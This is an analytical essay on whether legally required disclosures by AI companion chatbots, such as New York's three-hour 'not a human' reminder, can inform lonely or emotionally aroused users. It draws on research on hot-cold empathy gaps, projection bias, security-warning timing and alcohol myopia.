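# Risk disclosures to emotionally aroused users: why they fail and what might work

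## What AI companion disclosures say, and what counts as failure

An AI companion is a chatbot that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. People seek comfort, advice or romance from dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Since 2025, a growing number of laws have required the companies that run these systems to disclose certain facts to users, above all that they are talking to a machine. In explaining its rule, the New York State Senate described users of companion chatbots as often vulnerable people looking for someone to talk to. Research on warnings in several other fields bears on whether a notice can inform people in that condition.

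Suppose a woman in Buffalo opens her companion app at 9 p.m. A line at the top of the screen reads, "You are not communicating with a human." She has seen it before and starts typing. By 11 she is describing her divorce, and the companion answers warmly and asks how she has been sleeping. At midnight, just after she asks whether it would miss her, the line appears again.

New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice need only convey, in speech or writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". It need not mention feelings or risks, and its timing doesn't depend on what the conversation is about. The statute's definitions leave open what makes an interaction "continuing",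 so someone who talks for forty minutes six times a day may see only one notice.

### Four kinds of disclosure

New York's reminder is an identity disclosure, which states that the user is talking to an AI and not a person. A non-mutuality disclosure states that the AI does not feel or return the user's attachment. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), a March 2025 bill, would have made operators announce, in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type, that the companion is a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The reminder law that New York enacted contains no such sentence. A North Carolina proposal, SB 624, went further. According to Frei and Sparzynski's *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025), it would require companions to disclose that they are statistical models that mimic conversation and that they do not experience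 emotions like love or lust, and would require users to acknowledge that they understood.

The difference matters in practice for the woman in Buffalo. She asked whether the companion would miss her, not whether it was human, and an identity disclosure leaves her to work out the answer to her question.

A dependency-risk disclosure states that use may lead to emotional dependence or related harm. Emotional dependence means relying on an AI for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. According to the New York State Senate's page for *Assembly Bill A9317* (2025), the bill would require a warning that a companion chatbot "can foster dependency and carries a psychological risk". The warning would appear on the website that hosts the chatbot, so a user would see it before a conversation, if at all, and probably in a calmer mood than during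 a late-night conversation.

Finally, an intent disclosure states what the company has built or instructed the system to get the user to do. It might reveal that the company has instructed the companion to prolong the chat when the user says goodbye, or to suggest a paid subscription once she confides in it. She could know that she is talking to a machine without knowing any of this.

### What the law requires

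New York's rule, in force since 5 November 2025, defines a companion more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system counts only if it remembers earlier interactions and preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on matters personal to the user. The definition also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The rule may well not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

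California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, which brings in some general-purpose chatbots, but it requires less disclosure to adults. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires a notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" only where a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The Buffalo user downloaded a companion app and chose its name and personality, so she is unlikely to think it is human, and in San Francisco she might receive no notice. For users the operator knew to be minors, the law as first enacted required disclosure without that condition and, by default, a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human and that the user should take a break. California has since replaced this rule with effect from 2027, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. SB 243 also requires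 operators to warn every user that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but the warning doesn't have to specify any risk.

Twelve state companion chatbot laws had been enacted by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine, including Colorado's and Washington's, start in 2027. All twelve require providers to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the user is communicating with an AI system and not a human being. Some require the notice at the outset, others require it to be repeated or permanently visible in long conversations, and several are stricter for minors. Washington also requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user that it is human.

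The states all require an identity disclosure. Several also address emotional dependence, but they do so by restricting how a chatbot may behave with minors, not by telling users about it. New York has now done the same. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a further law in October 2026. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits outputs that suggest to users under eighteen that a companion is human, alive or "experiences human emotions". The act therefore bans chatbots from giving minors the false impression that a non-mutuality disclosure would try to correct, but it leaves the three-hour reminder unchanged.

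Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Frei and Sparzynski worried in 2025 that this exception would exempt most AI companions, since a user who has built her own character can hardly doubt that it is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) largely address this concern, although they do not bind the courts. They limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt" and do not allow it for systems open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others for whom the artificial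 nature is less obvious.

The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases. It expects periodic reminders in riskier cases, including conversations in which users may be in emotional distress and products to which they may become attached, such as AI companions, but it doesn't say how often. It also cautions providers about habituation, or "banner blindness", the tendency to stop seeing a notice that is always there. The guidelines leave providers to balance reminders against the risk of habituation.

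None of these rules requires an intent disclosure. The guidelines come closest, by requiring AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings or negotiations, to disclose whom they are acting for. This identifies the party behind the system but not its purposes.

### When a disclosure fails

Whether the midnight notice succeeded depends on its purpose, which its supporters describe differently. The Commission wants people to make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. The New York governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reposted as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, listed the reminder under "Interrupt extended use". In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, granted that users know they are talking to an AI but said they begin to treat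 it as a human anyway. He said the reminder "interrupts that process" before feelings take hold, so by his account it doesn't need to teach users anything.

Five questions help in judging any disclosure. First, does the user notice it? A line that scrolls away unread while she is typing doesn't inform her. Second, does she understand it? "Not a human" is easy to understand, but "carries a psychological risk" doesn't tell her which risk, how likely it is or who faces it. Third, is it new to her? Identity disclosures have the most trouble with this question, because many users already know what they are talking to. Fourth, does she give it weight when she is deciding whether to send another message, share a secret, follow a piece of advice or pay for an upgrade? A person can recite a fact correctly and still leave it out of the decision. Fifth, does her behaviour change afterwards?

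Success on one of these questions is little evidence of success on the next. A survey finding that nine in ten users remember the notice would show that they noticed it, but not that it affected what they did. Operators have little legal reason to find out whether it did. The annual report that SB 243 will require from July 2027 covers crisis referrals and the protocols for handling suicidal thoughts, so a company could file it every year without learning whether any user had read the notice.

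Changes in behaviour are the easiest result to misread, although they look like the most rigorous test of a disclosure. A user who reads and understands the notice may carry on because she values the conversation, and she loses nothing by doing so. Another might close the app because the interruption annoyed her, having learned nothing. A third might stop at her lowest point, when nobody else is awake to talk to, and be worse off for it. Failure to inform and failure to protect therefore need to be judged separately. A disclosure fails to inform if the user misses it, misunderstands it, already knew what it said or gives it no weight when she chooses. It fails to protect if harmful use continues despite it. If Bores is right, a reminder could fail to inform and still protect, just by interrupting the conversation.

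Some purposes of disclosure survive even if no user ever behaves differently. One is respect. The Commission writes of a right to be informed and ties transparency to personal autonomy and human dignity, and on that view the company owes the woman in Buffalo the truth about what she is talking to even if the truth changes nothing. (An identity disclosure pays only part of that debt, if what she is mistaken about is the companion's affection.)

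Disclosure rules also help establish legal responsibility, because it is easier to verify that a notice appeared on time than to prove that a companion made someone dependent. Gothamist reported that New York's attorney general enforces the reminder requirement, and SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company might, however, cite its notice as a defence, arguing that the user was told. SB 243 partly addresses this by providing that its duties do not relieve an operator of duties under other law, and the European Commission points out that a system can comply with Article 50 and still be unlawful.

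### The argument under test

There is a general reason to doubt that the midnight notice informs, and better wording would not remove it. It turns on the difference between a hot state, in which a person is in the grip of a strong feeling or bodily drive such as craving, pain, fear, sexual arousal or acute loneliness, and a cold state, in which no such feeling or drive is strong. The reasoning has five steps:

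1. People often make risky choices about AI companions in hot states.
2. Hot states change how people weigh information.
3. People do not foresee this.
4. So disclosures that reach them in a hot state inform little.
5. So choices that they make in advance, while calm, protect better.

Step 3 describes part of what psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of people who are calm to misjudge what they would want or do when emotionally aroused, and vice versa. The choices in step 5 are precommitments, which restrict or penalise one's own later choices. The woman in Buffalo would make one if she set her app, over breakfast, to lock at eleven.

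If the argument is sound, some current policy has its timing backwards. The Commission wants reminders in emotionally charged conversations, and Frei and Sparzynski suggest that legislators consider confining periodic reminders to emotional or intimate ones. Step 4 predicts that reminders will inform users least in those conversations. Bores's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion about timing, because an interruption is most useful when attachment is forming.

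Some steps are less certain than others. The first is a claim about how often something happens, and it won't hold for every choice, since someone may subscribe while calm. Step 4 follows from step 2 only if emotion strongly weakens the warning's effect, not if it merely changes how people weigh information. Fear, for example, might lead someone to give a warning more weight than they would when calm.

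A reminder may also have no effect because the user already knew the information in it, in which case she would ignore it just as readily when calm. To show that emotional arousal is to blame, a researcher has to give the same message to emotionally aroused people and calm people and find that it has less effect on the aroused group. A study showing only that companion users disregard a notice fits either explanation.

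Step 5 is the least secure, because advance limits could fail even if disclosures fail completely. People have to set the limits, and the limits have to still work at midnight. Step 3 makes this harder, because if the woman cannot foresee at breakfast how badly she will want to talk that night, she may set the lock too late or see no reason to set one.

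## The hot-cold empathy gap

To pick a sensible time for the lock on her app, the woman in Buffalo has to predict at breakfast how much she will want to talk at midnight. Researchers have studied such predictions for hunger, pain, craving and sexual arousal. People usually predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size.

People make this mistake both when they are calm and when they are emotional. In a cold-to-hot gap, a calm person underestimates how strongly a feeling drives behaviour. In a hot-to-cold gap, a person with a strong feeling doesn't see how much of what they want comes from it, so they expect to go on wanting it after the feeling has passed. Either gap can concern one's own future, one's own past or another person. The table shows how each would look in her case.

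| Whose state? | Cold-to-hot | Hot-to-cold |
|---|---|---|
| Her own, in future | At breakfast she expects to log off easily tonight | At midnight she expects to want the companion just as much tomorrow afternoon |
| Her own, in the past | The next morning she blames last night on weak will | At midnight she can't see why she set a lock that morning |
| Someone else's | A calm friend wonders why she doesn't just close the app | Feeling lonely, she assumes that her sister must be lonely too |

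In *Changing Places*, a review of this research, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) found fewer demonstrations of hot-to-cold gaps than of cold-to-hot ones. They suspect that researchers have concentrated on the direction that matters more for addiction and sex. The bottom row applies to lawmakers as well as friends. Lawmakers are presumably calm when they write disclosure rules, and may expect too much of a user who isn't.

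### Why calm people misjudge strong feelings

The idea goes back to the economist George Loewenstein, whose *Out of Control* (1996) tried to explain why people knowingly act against their own interests. He attributed this to what he called visceral factors, which include cravings, physical pain, moods, emotions, and drives such as hunger and sexual desire. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad), and it changes how much a person wants some things relative to others. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Unlike tastes, which change slowly, visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances and leave no lasting change in the person.

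How a feeling affects decisions depends on its intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly goes home early. Stronger feelings produce impulsive acts and struggles for self-control, and the strongest prevent people from deciding at all. Loewenstein wrote, "No one decides to fall asleep at the wheel, but many people do." A lonely user at midnight is probably somewhere in the middle, still making choices, but different ones than she would make when calm.

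Two of Loewenstein's seven propositions about these effects have opposite implications for limits chosen in advance. When people make plans, they give little weight to how they will feel later, and they also underestimate how much those feelings will drive what they do. In his example, a person going to bed feels no sympathy for her groggy self the next morning, so she is quite willing to put the alarm clock across the room. But if she doesn't foresee how groggy she will be, she may not think it necessary. Likewise, a user may be willing to set a lock on a companion app but see no need for it.

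Loewenstein attributes the underestimate to people's poor memory for feelings. They can remember that a pain was terrible and what caused it, but they can seldom bring the sensation back. He describes a survey by the psychologist Stephen Morley in which 59% of respondents could recall some aspect of how a past pain had felt, 41% could recall nothing of the sensation, and none felt the pain again while remembering it. A calm person predicting a strong feeling therefore has to rely on a description of it.

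### Forecasts of pain, craving and arousal

In a 1984 study that Loewenstein recounts, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during labour. Most said they would rather avoid it, but most of them changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so experience did not eliminate the empathy gap. No one switched before labour started. Loewenstein took this as evidence that the pain itself changed the choice, because present bias (giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits) should have led some women to switch as the birth approached.

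Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, ran a more controlled test with 98 smokers in three groups. Two groups predicted how much they would value smoking at a second session, when they would be craving a cigarette. One group made this prediction while craving, and the other while their craving was low. The third group attended a single high-craving session as a comparison. The smokers who predicted while their craving was low underestimated how much they would value smoking at the second session, but those who predicted while craving did not.

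This experiment is the closest to the breakfast decision, because the researchers could check each forecast against a craving the smoker later felt. It also bears on resolutions, because most smokers are not craving a cigarette when they decide to quit, as Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in its announcement of the study.

Sexual arousal seems closer to what happens on a companion app, but the evidence is weaker. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male undergraduates at Berkeley and sent them home with a laptop. The men answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), either in a calm state or while masturbating and looking at erotic photographs. In the aroused condition, the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. The main comparison uses the 24 men who answered in both states,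 at least a day apart.

Arousal changed what the men said they would do but barely affected their knowledge of the risks. Their average answer fell from 88 when calm to 69 when aroused on whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know. It rose from 20 to 45 on whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no. They were equally sure in both states that a woman can get pregnant even if the man withdraws (92 each time), and their belief that a good friend could give them a sexually transmitted disease hardly changed.

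If loneliness follows the same pattern, the midnight identity disclosure reminds the woman in Buffalo of something she hasn't forgotten.

The study is weak evidence on its own, as Ariely and Loewenstein largely acknowledged. The answers were hypothetical, so nobody knows whether the calm or the aroused ones better predicted what the men would have done, though the researchers suspected the aroused ones did. Arousal might also have made the men franker, but then the embarrassing questions should have shown the largest changes, and they didn't. All the participants were men, and they rated their own arousal without supervision.

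Twelve of them answered a third time, calm again, after the aroused session. Their answers matched those from their first calm session, which suggests that having recently been aroused taught them little about its effects. (Twelve people are too few to rule out some learning.)

A snack experiment complicates the advice to choose while calm. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007), a doctoral thesis on the empathy gap, describes offering people money if they could keep a snack of their choice for a week without eating it. Those who were hungry when they chose tended to pick one they liked less, while those who had just eaten generally took their favourite. The hungry participants were more likely to earn the money. They could feel how strong the temptation was, and took precautions. By the same reasoning, the woman in Buffalo might choose a stricter lock in the evening, when she is starting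 to feel lonely, than at breakfast.

### Judging the past and other people

She might also decide to change something the morning after, and her decision will depend on how she explains the night before. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) tested whether people's present state affects such explanations. The thesis describes the three experiments in detail.

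In the first experiment, 78 students at the University of Amsterdam read about a student who had studied less than he meant to. He blamed tiredness, and his parents suggested other causes, such as a lack of motivation. Some participants had just spent twenty minutes memorising nine-digit numbers, some had spent ten, and the rest had done nothing tiring. On a seven-point scale, the most tired group rated the influence of fatigue at 5.54, the moderately tired at 4.82 and the rested at 4.00. The rested group gave more weight to the student's discipline, motivation and willpower than the most tired group did (4.78 against 3.56).

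In another of the experiments, people explained their own behaviour. Forty students took a memory test with one arm in ice water. Ten minutes later the researchers told them, falsely, that they had done badly. Before explaining their score, half put the arm back in ice water and half put it in room-temperature water. The students who were in pain again blamed the cold more (5.40 against 4.42) and their own character less. The experiment shows that explanations shift with present feeling and can do so within minutes. It doesn't show which group was mistaken, because the researchers had invented the score and there is no right answer about how much of it the pain explained.

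If the woman in Buffalo reasons like the students in warm water, she will wake up and conclude that she lacked willpower. She may then resolve to try harder the next night, even though a lock would help her more.

The remaining experiment, with 148 students, tested whether instructions could reduce the gap. The researchers asked some of the rested students to judge as if they were tired, and reminded some of the tired ones not to let their own fatigue affect their ratings. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. Nordgren concluded that efforts to help people overcome the gap are likely to fail. That goes somewhat beyond the result, since the students received a single instruction about a fictional stranger and had no chance to practise. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that telling users they may feel more attached at night than they expect would help much.

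People make similar errors when judging how others feel. In an experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, researchers at a campus gym asked people about three hikers lost without food or water, choosing at random whether to ask before or after the workout. Of those asked before exercising, 57% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 88% of those asked afterwards, who were thirsty themselves. The share who thought thirst would bother them more if they were in the hikers' place rose by about as much, from 61% to 92%. A statistical analysis suggested that people judged the hikers' feelings by first imagining themselves in that situation.

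### Projection bias

These experiments show that a gap exists but not how large it is in general. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave it a mathematical form. They assumed that a person's forecast lies between the truth about her future preferences and her preferences now:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

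Utility means how much something is worth to the person. The number α (alpha) measures the bias on a scale from 0, where she predicts her future wants perfectly, to 1, where she expects to want tomorrow exactly what she wants today.

Suppose a late-night chat is worth 2 to the woman in Buffalo when she is calm and 10 when she is lonely, and the lost sleep is a harm of 7. Let α be 0.5. At breakfast, when she is calm, she predicts that the chat will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 that night. Since 6 is less than 7, she expects to stop in time and sees no need for a lock. At midnight she is lonely and the chat is worth 10, which is more than 7, so she keeps chatting.

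The mistake here is the forecast. Continuing the conversation is the right choice by the values she holds at midnight, and the model doesn't include a way to decide whether the values she holds at breakfast should count for more. Calling the conversation harmful requires a further claim, such as that it has a bad consequence she overlooks at the time.

The formula also applies in reverse. At midnight she predicts that a chat the next afternoon, when she will be calm, will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, although it will be worth only 2, so she would overpay for a subscription. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that this error tends to accumulate when buying is easier than undoing the purchase. A user who turns down an upgrade on twenty calm evenings and accepts it on one lonely night still ends up with it. In his 1996 paper, Loewenstein noted that high-pressure sellers insist on an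 immediate decision, presumably because they recognise that feelings subside. A company that offered the upgrade just after a user had confided in her companion would benefit for the same reason.

The example depends on the size of α, which must be above 0.375 for her to wrongly expect that she will stop. A study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues use as evidence, gives a rough estimate. Office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, at a time of day when they could expect to be either hungry or full. They were also either hungry or full when they chose. The figures are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack.

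| State when choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Full | 56 | 26 |

Workers who were full but expected to be hungry chose unhealthy snacks less often than those who were hungry at both times (56% against 78%). They had allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. If the percentages are treated as utilities, which is crude, α is about 0.42 for these workers and about 0.31 for those who were hungry and expected to be full. An experiment with coffee mugs gave a similar result. Owners wanted $6.37 on average to part with a mug and other people would pay $1.85, and when each side guessed the other's price, the errors implied an α of about 0.45. With an α of 0.31, the woman in Buffalo would predict a value of 7.5 and foresee that she would carry on, but with 0.42 she would predict 6.6 and fail to foresee this.

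The figure for snacks may not apply to loneliness. Loewenstein and colleagues themselves say that a single α is too restrictive as a general rule, since a person may be worse at predicting addiction than thirst. *Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation*, an early report on a field trial with smokers, could not reject an α of 1 for long-run addiction. An α of 1 would mean that smokers failed entirely to foresee how a change in their addiction would change their wish to smoke. But this result doesn't establish that α is 1, because an imprecise estimate would also be compatible with much lower values.

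Other field studies infer the bias from purchases. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, reasoned that people who order winter goods because the day is freezing will regret it more often. They estimated that a return was 3.95 percent more likely when the day of the order was 30°F colder, which is a small effect for such a large drop. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether buyers chose a convertible or a four-wheel-drive. Projection bias could explain that result, but so could salience, since sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to a folding roof.

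One field result has not held up. *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2014) reported that people who were paid to go to the gym still went more often after the payments stopped, and that these participants had not predicted this. The later *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* showed that this finding relied on misreported estimates. The correct estimates do not confirm that a habit formed, so there was no clear change for participants to predict.

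### Where arousal made little difference

Step 2 of the argument under test is that hot states change how people weigh information. One experiment suggests that they do so for fewer choices than this implies. *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (Jahedi, Deck and Ariely, 2016) showed sexually explicit images to 91 men and pictures of everyday objects to 53 others. Each man saw an image before each of 80 short tasks and was paid real money for one task picked at random. With 144 participants and real payments, the experiment avoids two of the main weaknesses of the Berkeley study.

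The images made almost no difference to most of the tasks. When choosing between money now and money a week later, the aroused men took the larger sum 63.7% of the time and the others 62.5%. The two groups were also about equally likely to pick the healthier of two snacks, and did equally well at arithmetic. Jahedi and colleagues found two modest effects. When they stood to gain money, aroused men more often chose whichever option, a gamble or a sure payment, had the higher average payoff (61% against 51%). They also did slightly worse on an estimation task that began with an irrelevant number. Three earlier studies had found that men were much more impatient about money after seeing sexual images, a result this study did not replicate.

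It is weaker evidence against the empathy gap. The men rated their arousal during the study at an average of 2.74 out of 5, so many were probably less aroused than the Berkeley students had to be. They also made no predictions about another state, so the experiment tested whether arousal changes choices, not whether people foresee the change. The result on money is also consistent with Loewenstein's account. He argued in 1996 that a visceral factor changes the value of things associated with it, and that a hungry person would probably choose between money now and money later as anyone else would.

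On that reading, loneliness should raise the value of the conversation without impairing the user's judgement in general. A lonely user might compare two phone contracts as carefully as usual but still misjudge what one more hour with her companion is worth.

### Loneliness, grief and infatuation

None of these experiments made anyone lonely, bereaved or infatuated. The nearest evidence concerns embarrassment and rejection. In one study that Nordgren recounts, students said whether they would perform a mime in front of their class a week later for a small payment. When the day came, far fewer were willing to do it. In 2007, Nordgren knew of no other published study that had found the gap outside bodily drives, and he called its extension to other emotions "tentative".

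Van Boven and colleagues later described several experiments on social anxiety, including one in which people overestimated how willing others would be to dance to "Super Freak" before a large audience for $5. Rejection is even closer to loneliness than social anxiety is. A paper on rejection, *Empathy gaps for social pain: Why people underestimate the pain of social suffering* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011), supports extending the empathy gap to hurt feelings, though being hurt by other people is not quite the same as missing them.

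Loewenstein's work gives a reason to expect a large gap for loneliness. He argued that people can revive an emotion if they can picture what set it off. An insult, for example, still stings when one thinks about it. Moods without an obvious object, such as sadness, are harder to call up, so he expected people to be especially likely to underestimate them. Loneliness at midnight often has no specific trigger. Grief and infatuation have an object, so by this reasoning a calm person should foresee them somewhat better.

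People tend to make a different error about grief, overestimating how much a bad event will affect their long-term happiness. In one study that Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin cite, healthy people predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on chronic dialysis, where 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. This error is about how an event will make someone feel, whereas the empathy gap is about what the feeling will make her do. The woman in Buffalo could easily make both errors, overestimating how long her divorce will make her miserable and underestimating how long the misery will keep her talking tonight. Sorrow may also affect behaviour differently from craving. Van Boven and colleagues note that it tends to make people withdraw and become passive, and a withdrawn person might use a companion more or stop opening the app.

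Infatuation is harder to classify as a visceral factor. It overlaps with sexual desire, so the Berkeley results are relevant, but those men were aroused only while they answered a questionnaire, and infatuation can last for months. It is also often pleasant, while people want most visceral states to end.

A direct test could copy the smoking experiment. Researchers would ask companion users, some of them lonely at that moment and some not, to predict how long they would talk to the app on their next lonely evening, and then compare the predictions with the app's records. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied a similar product, social media, and found that users pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. They did not compare lonely users with calm ones, so their results can't show that emotion causes these errors.

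How long the emotional state lasts may matter most. A smoker's craving passes, leaving calm hours in which to plan for the next one. Someone who has been lonely for a year may be as lonely at breakfast as at midnight. She might accurately predict how she will feel that evening, because she already feels that way, but she would have no cold state in which to set a limit.

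## How arousal affects the use of a warning

The aroused men in the Berkeley experiment still knew the risks of sex, but that knowledge influenced their answers less. People can fail to use a true warning in three ways, which need different remedies.

The woman in Buffalo may miss the notice that appears at midnight because she is looking at the sentence she is typing. She may read it but not be thinking of it ten minutes later, when she accepts the app's offer of a paid upgrade. Or she may remember it as she accepts, but give more weight to the comfort of the conversation.

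If a user doesn't notice a warning, better wording does little, and the warning needs a different position, size or timing. Plain words do help a user who looks at the warning but doesn't understand it. If she has stopped thinking about the warning, it has to reappear when she makes the choice it concerns, and wording helps if it connects the fact to that choice. Better wording can help most when comfort matters more to her than the warning only because the harm sounds abstract. If she understands the harm and still prefers the conversation, the wording doesn't need fixing.

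### Warnings that interrupt a task

People can also disregard a warning because they are busy, even when they feel no strong emotion. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied this with computer security warnings in *More Harm Than Good?*. They started from dual-task interference, the loss of performance when people attempt two tasks at once, even simple ones. This may happen because the tasks share a limited mental capacity, or because both need a mental operation that can serve only one task at a time.

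In the first experiment, people in a brain scanner memorised a number and had to recall it shortly afterwards. Sometimes a security warning appeared in between. Vance's *What Does the Brain Tell Us about Usable Security?* reports that participants acted against the advice in 22.9% of these warnings. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in remembering facts, was much lower than when participants had only the warning to deal with. The size of this drop predicted how often they acted against the advice. When the warning came just after the memory task, activity was about as high as when there was no other task.

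The participants had to respond to each warning, so they are unlikely to have missed it. Jenkins and colleagues reasoned that busy people struggle to recall what they have learned about security when they need it.

A second experiment, run online with a web-browser warning, confirmed that better timing reduces the problem. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* lists the end of a video and the wait for a page to load among the good moments for a warning. In a related experiment, reported by Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues in *When Training Gets Trumped*, people followed earlier security training 31% more when they were not in the middle of something else.

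New York's three-hour reminder appears regardless of what the user is doing. A companion app could easily hold the reminder until she has stopped typing or has come back from a break. That would probably inform her better, but it would also interrupt her less, and Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member, wanted the reminder to interrupt users.

None of these security tasks was emotional, so if companion users are found to ignore notices at midnight, the cause may be interruption rather than emotion. If users ignore notices because they are in the middle of a sentence, they will also ignore them at other times of day.

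### Alcohol and the strongest cue

Loewenstein argued in 1996 that intense feelings narrow attention to the present and to whatever would satisfy them. If so, aroused users should pay little attention to a notice at the edge of the screen. But some of the most relevant experiments on warnings used alcohol to narrow attention, and in several of them participants heeded the warning.

Claude Steele and Robert Josephs set out alcohol myopia theory in 1990. Under the theory, drinking reduces how much information people can process, so they respond mainly to whatever stands out most (Sevincer and Oettingen, 2014, *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment*). That is often the temptation, so drinkers can seem to have lost their inhibitions. But if a reason for caution stands out more, they should be more careful than sober people.

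The theory also implies that alcohol matters most when people have reasons both to act and to hold back. *Alcohol and social behavior I* (Steele and Southwick, 1985) combined 34 studies of twelve social behaviours. Drinkers behaved a tenth of a standard deviation more extremely than sober people when there was little such conflict, and a full standard deviation more extremely when there was a lot. If loneliness works the same way, it should have little effect on a user who sees no reason to stop and a large effect on one who is torn between continuing the conversation and going to bed.

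In *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*, MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) tested the theory in four studies of people's intentions to have sex without a condom. When the situation contained cues that encouraged sex, drinkers reported riskier intentions than sober people. When it contained subtle cues for caution, the two groups were equally cautious. When it contained a strong cue for caution, drinkers were more cautious than sober people.

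In part of this research, described in Salon's *Safety in a glass?* (2000), researchers stamped the hands of patrons in Calgary bars with "AIDS Kills", "Safe Sex" or a happy face. The patrons took a breath test, read about a sexual encounter and said what they would do. Drunk patrons were more likely than sober people to intend unsafe sex if their stamp was a happy face, but half as likely if it was "AIDS Kills".

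This result is the main counterexample to step 4 of the argument under test, that people learn little from disclosures they receive in a hot state. The two-word stamp probably told nobody anything new, yet it seems to have influenced drunk people more than sober ones. However, the patrons reported only their intentions, so the result doesn't show that some drunks "have safer sex", as Salon's subheading announced. They were also reading about an encounter, which is easier to resist than a real partner.

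Sevincer and Oettingen described a similar reversal, in which the cautionary fact came from the participants themselves. Students named an important personal goal that they thought they were unlikely to reach, such as becoming a professional soccer player, and then drank either alcohol or a placebo. The two groups gave similar answers to questions about their commitment, such as how disappointed they would be to fail. For other students, the researchers added the clause "that you think you are unlikely to attain" in bold type to every question. Among these students, those who drank alcohol were less committed to the goal than those who drank the placebo.

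In another of their experiments, students wrote freely about an important goal. Those who had drunk alcohol wrote more about how attractive the goal was and less about whether they could achieve it. They also felt strongly committed to it even when they had earlier rated their chances as low. They had given that rating only minutes before, so they probably still remembered it but weren't thinking about it.

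These results are relevant to identity disclosures, which are usually weak because users already know what they are talking to. A familiar fact can still change a choice if it appears as part of the choice. For the woman in Buffalo, the equivalent would be an upgrade button that read "Subscribe to a program that cannot miss you". A line shown at the top of the screen an hour earlier is much less like what the drinkers saw.

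Reminders that leave people to recall the message themselves have a weaker record. The University of Waterloo's *Breaking the link between alcohol and bad decisions* describes students who watched a video about people with HIV and then wore a friendship bracelet as a reminder. By the end of the semester, they were more likely to have followed the video's advice than students who had only watched it. But *Cue-Reminders to Prevent Health-Risk Behaviors* (van Leeuwen, Onrust and colleagues, 2019) reports a recalculated effect for the bracelet of 0.46 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 1.36, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

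Their review covered six trials of such objects. One found a small benefit, four found no clear effect, and one found that the reminder backfired. In that trial, people watched a film about pressure to drink and then visited a bar. Those whose tables had coasters showing a symbol from the film drank more than the others. Such a coaster can help only if the drinker remembers what the symbol stands for, whereas "AIDS Kills" needs no explanation.

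### How far arousal resembles intoxication

The comparison between emotional arousal and drunkenness has some support. *Alcohol Myopia Revisited*, a 2010 review, applies alcohol myopia theory to disinhibited behaviour both with and without alcohol. But alcohol reduces a person's capacity to process information on any subject, while an emotion is about something in particular and makes some things more attractive.

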